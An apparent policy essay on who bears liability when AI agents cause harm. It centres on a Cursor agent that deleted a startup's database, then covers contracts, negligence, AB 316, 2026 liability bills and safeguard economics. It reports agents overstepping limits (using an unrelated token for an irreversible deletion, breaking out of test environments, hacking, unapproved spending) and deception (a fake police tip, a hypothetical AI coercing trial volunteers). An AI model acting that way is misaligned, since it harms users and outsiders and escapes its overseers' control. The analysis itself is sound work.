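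Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane's first message that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. Crane's lawyers could quote that as an admission, though Cooper seems to have written it before anyone had investigated. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway later said the data was back. The lasting harm was therefore probably a few days of disruption and extra work, much less than Crane feared when he wrote his post.

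When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which many people called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which alter the saved history of a project's code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so Cursor could argue that the agent did not break that rule.

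### What each party controlled

- Anthropic, the model developer, trained the model, which affects how readily it asks before doing something irreversible.
- Cursor, the toolmaker, gave the model its standing instructions and decided which commands needed a human's approval.
- Railway, the host, decided what a token could do, whether a deletion needed confirmation and where to keep backups.
- PocketOS, the customer, gave the agent access to its files and chose whether to keep a recent copy of its data elsewhere.

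TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane blamed Railway and Cursor more than the model. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that much of the internet blamed Crane. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access "it had been handed". The word "handed" is a little unfair to PocketOS, which had left the token in a file without knowing what the token could do.

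### The precautions and their cost

PocketOS could have kept a daily copy of the database with another storage company. Storage costs a few cents per gigabyte a month, so the main expense would have been a day or two of an engineer's time to set up and test the backups. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS could also have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, which costs almost nothing. But it could not have used a more limited token, according to Crane, because every Railway token had full powers. Customers had been asking for limited ones for years.

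Railway could have kept deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them. This might take a few weeks of engineering and some extra storage, and would also help customers whose human staff delete the wrong thing. Limited tokens would probably take longer to build. Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested that Railway ask for the volume's name, but an agent can type a name as easily as a person can. Crane's other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would work better as long as the agent can't read the messages.

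Cursor could have stopped the agent before it used a token from outside its task. Crane says Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails". But the agent sent the deletion as an ordinary web request, so a filter that looked only for dangerous commands on the user's own computer might have missed it. A stricter filter would be fairly easy to write, but it would send users more approval requests, which they tend not to read.

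Anthropic could have trained the model to stop and ask before any irreversible step nobody had requested. This is probably the most expensive precaution, since it takes repeated training and testing, and it could make the model stop unnecessarily during routine work. It would protect users of every coding tool and every host, but not reliably enough to replace the other precautions.

### The cheapest avoider

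Law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to weigh the cost of a precaution against the accidents it would prevent, and a court does not have to work out the right precaution.

Suppose one Railway customer in 1,000 loses a database to a mistaken deletion each year, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss is $100 a year per customer. A separate backup costs each customer $150 a year, including staff time. Delaying deletions costs Railway $200,000 a year, or $4 for each of its 50,000 customers. Railway is then the cheapest avoider, although it spends far more in total than any single customer would.

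The answer may be different for other accidents. If a fire destroys Railway's data centre, a delay before deletion doesn't help, but a backup stored elsewhere saves the data. If an agent deletes files on its user's own laptop, there is no host, so the toolmaker or the model developer may be in the best position to prevent the loss.

The cheapest avoider also has to know about the risk. PocketOS could have moved the token at no expense, but it had no reason to do so while it thought the token only managed web addresses. Railway knew what its tokens could do and could have warned customers when they created one. In later work with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi therefore asked who was best placed to weigh the costs and act on the result. On Crane's account, Railway was best placed to deal with the token and the missing confirmation, while PocketOS could fairly easily have found out about the backups.

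Several parties can therefore qualify to bear the same loss. If a court put all of it on Railway, customers would have less reason to keep their own backups. Railway, in turn, would have less reason to change a design that endangers every customer if PocketOS had to bear the whole loss.

### What contracts do to the result

Businesses often decide in advance, by contract, who will bear a loss. A provider may supply its service "as is", which disclaims any promise that it will work properly. The provider may also exclude liability for some kinds of loss and cap what it pays for the rest.

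In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms generally excluded lost profits and lost data and capped liability at the customer's fees for the previous twelve months. OpenAI's terms for individual users set the cap at twelve months' fees or $100, whichever was greater. Amazon's cloud agreement also used a twelve-month cap and made customers responsible for backing up their own content. Under a twelve-month cap, a company that pays $200 a month can recover at most $2,400 of a $100,000 loss, and may recover nothing if the contract excludes lost data.

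An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. AI developers commonly promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise doesn't cover a customer's loss when the model deletes its data. Customers can also indemnify their suppliers. If a rental firm sued a host over the lost bookings, a broad indemnity from PocketOS could make PocketOS pay the host's legal bill.

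There is a reasonable case for caps. A host that charges $20 a month can't tell whether a database contains a hobby project or a Saturday's bookings for dozens of rental firms. The customer knows, and can pay for extra backups or insurance. Without a cap, the host would have to charge all its customers for the risk of serving those with the most to lose. The case is weaker when the provider knows about the danger and the customer doesn't, as apparently happened with the token.

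Caps also have legal limits. California courts won't enforce a term that protects a company from liability for its own fraud, and they generally won't enforce one that covers gross negligence. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". They don't bind the rental firms either, unless those firms signed them. PocketOS seems to have used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic. In that case, it would have to sue Anthropic for negligence or another tort.

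### Why negligence often fails for financial loss

Courts usually let people sue for careless injury or property damage, but are much less willing to compensate purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory for about fourteen hours. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but nothing for the four further batches it could have melted if the power had stayed on.

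Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. California's supreme court applied this reasoning in 2019 to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. It ruled that local businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence for the loss of customers.

The rule has exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work on the building had kept customers away. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the work was partly for its benefit and the loss was easy to foresee. A rental firm could compare itself to the restaurant, but Railway would answer that it offered its service to the general public and had probably never heard of the firm.

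PocketOS could argue that its deleted database was damaged property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts. American courts also often refuse to let a customer use a negligence claim to get around the limits in a contract, so PocketOS's contracts probably cap its claims against Cursor and Railway. The rental firms don't face those caps, but they have weaker grounds to sue the two companies. Their best claim may be against PocketOS for breach of contract, unless that contract also caps damages.

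### California's AB 316

Cursor and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California law could apply to a dispute like this. The state's Assembly Bill 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the state's labour federation supported it. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remained. The final text keeps all other defences, so a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of "any other person or entity".

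If a rental firm sued PocketOS, PocketOS could not defend itself merely by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could argue that Railway's token came with no warning of its powers, or that nobody could have expected an agent to search unrelated files for a password. The second argument comes close to the prohibited defence, because autonomy often makes an agent's conduct hard to foresee. Courts will have to distinguish the two.

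Each incident also makes it harder for a toolmaker facing a later claim to argue that such a deletion was unforeseeable. Crane's post says that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug" in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes in September 2026.

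AB 316 may not apply to Railway, since Railway neither made nor used the agent. This probably matters little, because Railway would do better to blame PocketOS for leaving the token in a file than to blame the agent, which has no money.

If a negligence claim by PocketOS reached a jury, the jury could divide the fault. Suppose it put 40% on PocketOS, 40% on Railway, 15% on Cursor and 5% on Anthropic, for a loss of $100,000. PocketOS would bear $40,000 itself. California generally lets a claimant collect the rest of a financial loss, here $60,000, from any one liable defendant, which can then seek contributions from the others. By contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation under Florida's rules. The jury probably couldn't assign a share to the agent, since that would amount to the prohibited defence.

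The law therefore creates no new liability and does not remove the obstacles to claims for financial loss. It gives defendants a reason to keep records of what the other parties did.

### The FTC chairman's view

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), he objected to describing AI agents as actors that "break loose". Brinsa reports that he intends to oppose "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" throughout his chairmanship. He argued that when a person gives a tool an instruction and it obeys, nobody responds, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

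Ferguson added that when companies had blamed systems for escaping human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed instructions. This does not describe PocketOS very well because, by Crane's account, nobody told the agent to delete anything, and its instructions weighed against doing so. The comparison would fit better if it included access as well as instructions, because PocketOS, Cursor and Railway all helped to determine what the agent could reach. Hennis similarly points out that businesses deploying agents choose which systems and credentials the agents can use.

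His remarks are not law, and his record suggests he would make developers pay only in some cases. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, arguing that the provider of a tool with lawful uses should not be liable for every misuse. But he supported a case the FTC brought the same day against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do.

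The DoNotPay case is the more useful guide to PocketOS. The FTC could ask whether Cursor's advertised guardrails worked as described, or whether customers would expect a "backup" to disappear with the original. It would not need to show that anyone wanted the deletion. PocketOS could not bring such a case, because only the agency can enforce the FTC Act. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models for safety. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents and tests in which agents left their assigned environments.

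*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. The PocketOS case gives the experts some support, because a lawsuit might recover very little even though several parties may have been careless and there is a detailed record of what the agent did.

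### Insurance for what agents do

A company in PocketOS's position might do better to claim on its own insurance, but standard American general liability policies would seldom help, because they don't treat electronic data as tangible property. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to exclude harm arising from generative AI by adding optional clauses from Verisk, which drafts much of the industry's standard wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some directors' and professional liability policies.

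Cyber insurance is more promising, since it often pays to restore data and replace lost income. But some policies cover only attacks and security failures, and an insurer could argue that an agent using a valid token is neither. A policy that also covers accidental system failures would be safer. If the rental firms sued, PocketOS would need errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from a technology company's mistakes, though an AI exclusion could remove that protection.

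A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for claims caused by AI that performs worse than expected. These policies are better suited to a chatbot whose error rate rises from 5% to 15% than to an agent that works well for months and then deletes a database. AIUC, an American startup, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for companies whose agents pass.

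An insurer can also encourage precautions that no court has ordered. It could refuse to cover a company that has no separate backup, or charge a company less if its AI agents can't reach live data. But insurers don't have a long accident record to draw on, and they also have to worry that a fault in one popular model could cause losses at thousands of insured companies in the same week.

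## The liability bills of 2026 and what they would do to agent design

PocketOS might have recovered very little in court, and Hugging Face would have had to prove that OpenAI was careless. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would make such claims easier to win. A main finding of economic research on liability is that a strict rule may do little to change the behavior of a company with little money.

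The White House would rather rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that former White House AI czar David Sacks also prefers existing liability law to new rules, and that President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, Trump's new AI task force told companies to disclose such incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences.

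Bessent's words describe strict liability, but existing law mostly relies on negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence can still push AI companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised the common law as flexible enough to cover new technology but also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

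### Four proposals

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm, and property damage | Negligence for design and warnings; strict liability for a dangerous defect | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by AI agents | Lack of reasonable safeguards (developers); knowledge (operators) | Announced 1 October 2026 |
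| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties | Liability despite reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability | Published July 2026 for legislators to adopt |

#### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* to apply product liability to AI. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had "exercised all possible care". To prove a defective design, the claimant would normally need to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, like the temperature check in Elena's case. The claimant would not need to show this if the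 design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define that phrase.

The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody designed its agent to delete a database. It also covers purely financial loss, which the EU's directive does not, and bans contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. PocketOS could have used both provisions. But the section on who may sue lists individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, not companies. The heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer", so a court would have to decide whether the omission was deliberate.

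Deployers would usually avoid liability under the bill. A court would dismiss the claim against a deployer if the developer was in the case and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay instead. This would give businesses a reason to buy from developers with enough money to pay claims. The bill's definition of a deployer also includes people who use AI for personal purposes, so an individual like Andrew could in theory have to pay if the developer was bankrupt.

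Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that the bill would cover harm that happened before it became law, as long as the claimant sued afterwards. This might help victims, but it cannot make a product safer in time to prevent the harm they suffered.

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's bill with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy targets the gap in the CFAA, which requires intentional access. Ohm told the hearing that reports on that summer's hacks would "read like a criminal indictment" if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

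The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. 葉 (2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*) reports for a Taiwanese news service that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator (whoever runs the agent) would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring the cases.

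OpenAI knew its models could hack, since it was testing that ability when they broke into Hugging Face. Under this bill, a trial would therefore focus on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would have to prove the company intended the intrusion. Most capable coding models can hack to some extent, so the same would apply to almost every large developer.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, but Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. The difference matters because Murphy says executives could go to prison, and criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness. The rule for operators is also odd, because it seems to make liability depend on whether the agent was reckless. A court could avoid this by asking instead whether the operator knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Andrew would probably be safe on either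 reading, since he seems not to have known what the agent would do.

Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, said only that they had announced it.

#### The CLAIM Act and the model bill on catastrophes

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published her draft in October. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, although the claim would still be worth almost nothing, the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list could sue Anthropic without showing that the company had tested its model badly.

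The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be liable. If several of them contributed to the model, a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own, much as under California's AB 316.

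The Future of Life Institute (2026) justifies strict liability by comparing AI with blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities. It cites a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot remove, and the concentration of the activity in a few companies that profit from it. American courts consider the risk and whether reasonable care can remove it, but they usually also ask whether the activity is uncommon. A court might find that training the largest models is uncommon but using them is not.

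The model bill would not cover the deletion at PocketOS or, as far as anyone knows, any other incident an AI agent has caused. The Future of Life Institute (2026) addresses everyday accidents in a separate model bill on product liability.

The bills in Congress will lapse when the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new legislation that includes company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The new legislation would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

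### When a safeguard is worth buying

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that does a hospital's purchasing. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of finding a password it should not have, entering a supplier's computers and doing $10 million of damage. A safeguard that confines the agent to passwords its user has approved costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. This reduces the expected damage by $150,000 a year, from $200,000 to $50,000, so the safeguard is worth its cost.

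Whether a strictly liable developer buys it depends on how much of the damage the developer would actually pay for:

| The developer | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Yearly cost without it | Buys it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Can pay the full $10 million | $150,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Has only $4 million in assets | $120,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Bears half the loss | $125,000 | $100,000 | No |

A developer with only $4 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by only $60,000 a year. For a developer that can pay its full share but bears only half the loss, the safeguard saves $75,000 a year. Such a developer would have to bear more than two-thirds of the loss before the safeguard was worth buying. The Miami jury assigned Tesla only a third of the fault.

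If the hospital bears the other half of the loss, it can bargain with the developer. The hospital would also save $75,000 a year, so it could pay the developer $50,000 towards the safeguard and both would be better off. A supplier that bears the loss can't make this deal, because it has probably never heard of the agent. The case for liability is therefore strongest when the victim is an outsider, as under Trahan's draft.

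Putting the burden on companies that adapt a general model may also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) analyses a game in which one company builds the model, another adapts it, and they split the revenue. In this game, a weak safety standard for the adapting company alone can make the final product less safe than no standard would, roughly because the builder leaves more of the safety work to its partner. Stronger standards in the right place can benefit both companies. The analysis covers minimum standards rather than damages, so it gives only indirect support to the proposals that target developers.

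### Negligence compared with strict liability

Under negligence, a court asks whether the developer should have bought the safeguard. Under the classic test, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution would cost less than the expected harm it prevents. Omitting the purchasing agent's safeguard would clearly be careless by this test. A developer that buys it spends $100,000 and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, while one that does not faces $200,000 in expected damages. A developer with enough money therefore buys the safeguard under either rule.

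Strict liability and negligence lead to different results for precautions that courts don't know about. Suppose the developer's engineers think of a further check that costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.1%, preventing $40,000 of harm on average. A strictly liable developer would save that $40,000, so it would add the check. Under negligence, the developer would save nothing unless a court would have expected the check, which is unlikely if only the developer's engineers have thought of it.

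Negligence also depends more on proof. If victims could prove carelessness only half the time, the developer would expect to pay $100,000 without the safeguard, the same amount the safeguard costs. This is a real weakness, because the developer has most of the evidence about how a model was trained and tested. The AI LEAD Act would reduce it by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

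### Developers that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that strict liability can work slightly worse than negligence when defendants have too little money to pay full damages. In the hospital example, a strictly liable developer buys the safeguard only if it has more than about $6.7 million in assets. Under negligence, $5 million is enough, because the safeguard removes the developer's liability instead of only reducing it. A developer with $4 million doesn't buy the safeguard under either rule.

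Some companies choose to have few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards, such as workers' exposure to toxic chemicals, had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. AI developers could similarly put their riskiest agents in a subsidiary.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If a developer with $4 million must insure for the full $10 million, a fair premium is $200,000 a year without the safeguard and $50,000 with it. The safeguard and the lower premium together cost $150,000 a year, so the developer saves $50,000 by buying the safeguard, just as it would if it could pay the full $10 million itself.

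Insurance rewards a safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether it is there. If the insurer charges everyone the same, being careful doesn't lower anyone's premium. Leaking petrol tanks provide good evidence that insurers can encourage precautions. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied a US state that stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%, because insurers charged more for old tanks and owners replaced them. An insurer might find it easier to check an AI agent's permissions than a buried tank, but the developer can change the agent overnight, and insurers know far more about how tanks fail than about how agents do.

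### Lost innovation

Under negligence, the developer of the purchasing agent does not pay for the $50,000 of harm that remains after it buys the safeguard. Suppose it earns $130,000 a year from the agent before paying $100,000 for the safeguard. It makes a $30,000 profit and keeps selling the agent, although the harm to outsiders exceeds that profit. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the harm, lose $20,000, and stop selling. Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability can correct how much people engage in a risky activity as well as how carefully they do it.

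The weakness of this argument is that the developer's income may understate what the agent is worth. If the agent also saves hospitals $60,000 a year more than they pay for it, society gains $40,000 from keeping it on the market. A higher price might solve the problem, but a developer can't always charge for benefits that go to patients or to competitors who copy its ideas. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the wider economy.

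The evidence from other industries is mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that manufacturers facing higher liability costs generally spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2017) found that American states that capped damages against doctors had 14% fewer medical-device patents afterwards, probably because doctors had less need for safer devices.

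Galasso and Luo's later work supports the critics. After a small maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap material for the implants. DuPont mostly won, but large suppliers withdrew from the implant market, and patents for implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. The component theory in *Garcia* could have a similar effect. If plaintiffs routinely sue a model's developer when a small app company fails, developers may refuse to sell to companies that make medical or children's apps.

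Liability can also make customers less careful. Since 1994, American law has largely protected manufacturers of small planes from lawsuits once a plane is 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less likely after a plane reached that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Users of AI agents also control many of the risks, for example by deciding what the agents can access. A rule that compensates only outsiders largely avoids this problem, because users still bear their own losses.

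None of these studies concerns AI agents, and findings about products like jaw implants may not apply to purchasing agents. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that liability always stifles innovation or that more liability always makes products safer.

### Catastrophes and Weil's punitive damages

No insurer could pay for an AI-assisted pandemic, and a developer that caused one would go bankrupt long before it had fully compensated its victims. The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with a 1957 law that requires reactor operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law also caps their liability at that amount, so they have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has no such cap, but a developer could still pay only as much as its assets allowed.

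Because a court can't collect damages after a catastrophe, Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge developers for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and they suffer serious injuries. The same disregard for human welfare in a more capable system might have killed many people.

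The court would award the injured volunteers compensation plus punitive damages for that larger risk. Suppose a developer creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 million a year. If it also creates a 1% chance each year of a revealing accident that does $2 million of damage, punitive damages of $100 million per accident would cost it $1 million a year on average. The developer would then have as much reason to reduce the risk as if it could pay for the catastrophe. Weil would reserve such awards for accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely.

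The idea is sound in theory but has serious practical problems. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million chance reliably, and a jury that guessed one in 100,000 would award ten times as much. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil would not require here. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and this one is fifty times. Legislators could authorise larger awards, although the constitutional limit might still apply. A small developer could not pay them, so the plan also needs compulsory insurance. That developer would also have a strong incentive to hide an accident that revealed the risk.

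### Treating the agent like an employee

Weil's proposal on vicarious liability would cover more ordinary harm. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg current law could leave nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. Under his proposal, which resembles the rule for employers, a developer would be liable whenever a human who behaved as the agent did would have committed a civil wrong, even if the developer had been careful. Rhode Island legislators considered a bill of this kind in 2025.

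In the hospital example, a human buyer who used a stolen password to enter a supplier's computers would be liable, so the developer of an agent that did the same would be too. The supplier wouldn't have to identify a flaw in the model or suggest a better design. But if the agent ordered a reputable medicine that turned out to be contaminated, the developer would owe nothing, because a careful human buyer would have ordered it too. The rule is less strict than liability for all harm an agent causes, and would discourage fewer useful products.

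It also gives developers a reason to make agents ask permission whenever a sensible employee would. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) notes that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation. A human assistant would be expected to justify doing that.

Comparing an agent with a human employee gets harder as agents do things no employee could. An agent that compares a million invoices overnight might notice a fraud that every human buyer would miss. If it ignored the fraud, a court using a human standard would find nothing wrong, although a better agent would have prevented the loss. Courts could raise the standard to what a good AI agent would do, but they would then need expert evidence again.

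### Open-weight models

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, one that people download and run themselves. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the developer would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a modified version caused. The removal of a model's safety training is foreseeable, so the bill would cover many cases of misuse. Developers would have reason to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because that is harder to undo than later training to refuse requests. They would also have reason not to release the model at all, which would make it harder for outside researchers to study.

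The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability if a "substantial modification" alone caused the harm. The definition covers only changes that the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated. Developers know that people strip safeguards from open-weight models, so the exemption might not apply to the most common kind of tampering.

Liability may push users towards foreign models. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by requiring foreign developers to name a US representative who can receive court papers. If an American hospital used a free model whose foreign developer had not named one, the hospital could have to pay in the developer's place. That risk would give the hospital a strong reason to buy from a company that could be sued, even when a foreign model is free.

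### Permissions, approvals and hacking skills

A developer worried about negligence wants precautions that a court will recognise. Approval requests are a good choice because they are standard and easy to explain to a jury, and they leave a record that the user agreed. Their effect on safety is less certain, because people approve things without reading them. Under strict liability, asking for approval doesn't protect the developer if the harm still happens, so the developer has more reason to narrow what the agent can do. The password safeguard in the hospital example works even if nobody at the hospital is paying attention.

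Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would also be liable if its product did not do what the developer had explicitly promised, even if the developer had been careful. A company that advertised guardrails, as Cursor reportedly did, would have to make sure they stopped every kind of deletion it said they would, or promise less. The claimant would not have to show that a better guardrail was feasible.

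The AI Agent Accountability Act would give developers a reason to filter hacking requests and to use test environments with no route to the internet. It could also lead them to make their models worse at finding security flaws. That would make the models less useful to defenders, who have to find the flaws in a hospital's software, for example, before they can fix them. A developer could reduce this problem by offering the model's full ability to find flaws only to users it had checked.

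### Logs and hidden incidents

Whether a log helps a developer in a negligence case depends on whether the developer took care. If the purchasing agent's log shows that the safeguard was running, it supports the developer's defence. If the developer never bought the safeguard, the log helps the victim, and deleting it could cut the victim's chance of winning from certain to even. That would save the developer $100,000 a year in expected damages.

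Strict liability removes part of this incentive, because the victim doesn't need to prove carelessness. But the victim must still show that the agent caused the damage, and without a log that may be impossible. A court could presume that a missing log would have helped the victim, as the EU's directive does when a company withholds evidence. Keeping logs would then usually be cheaper than not keeping them.

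Other proposals would require records directly. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require agents that act on a user's behalf to keep real-time records of what they do and to get the user's specific consent before passing their authority to anyone else (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). But the user could tell the agent in advance to delete the records. Andrew could have done that before asking about the waiting list, leaving the person he displaced with nothing to show a court. The AI Kill Switch Act looks stronger on this point because companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including the model itself (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*).

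Reporting duties don't help if nobody looks for incidents. Anthropic went back through its own tests and found that its models had entered outside systems. If each discovery might cost millions of dollars, another developer could decide not to check. Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability normally gives companies good reason to learn about their risks, because they pay for the accidents anyway. That reason is weaker when outsiders will probably never trace an incident to the company, which can easily be the case with an AI agent's intrusion.

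Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA have usually escaped penalties from the aviation regulator, though their passengers can still sue. Congress could similarly reduce civil penalties for AI developers that report incidents quickly, and impose heavy ones for concealment. The White House task force has so far threatened penalties without offering to reduce them for prompt reporting.
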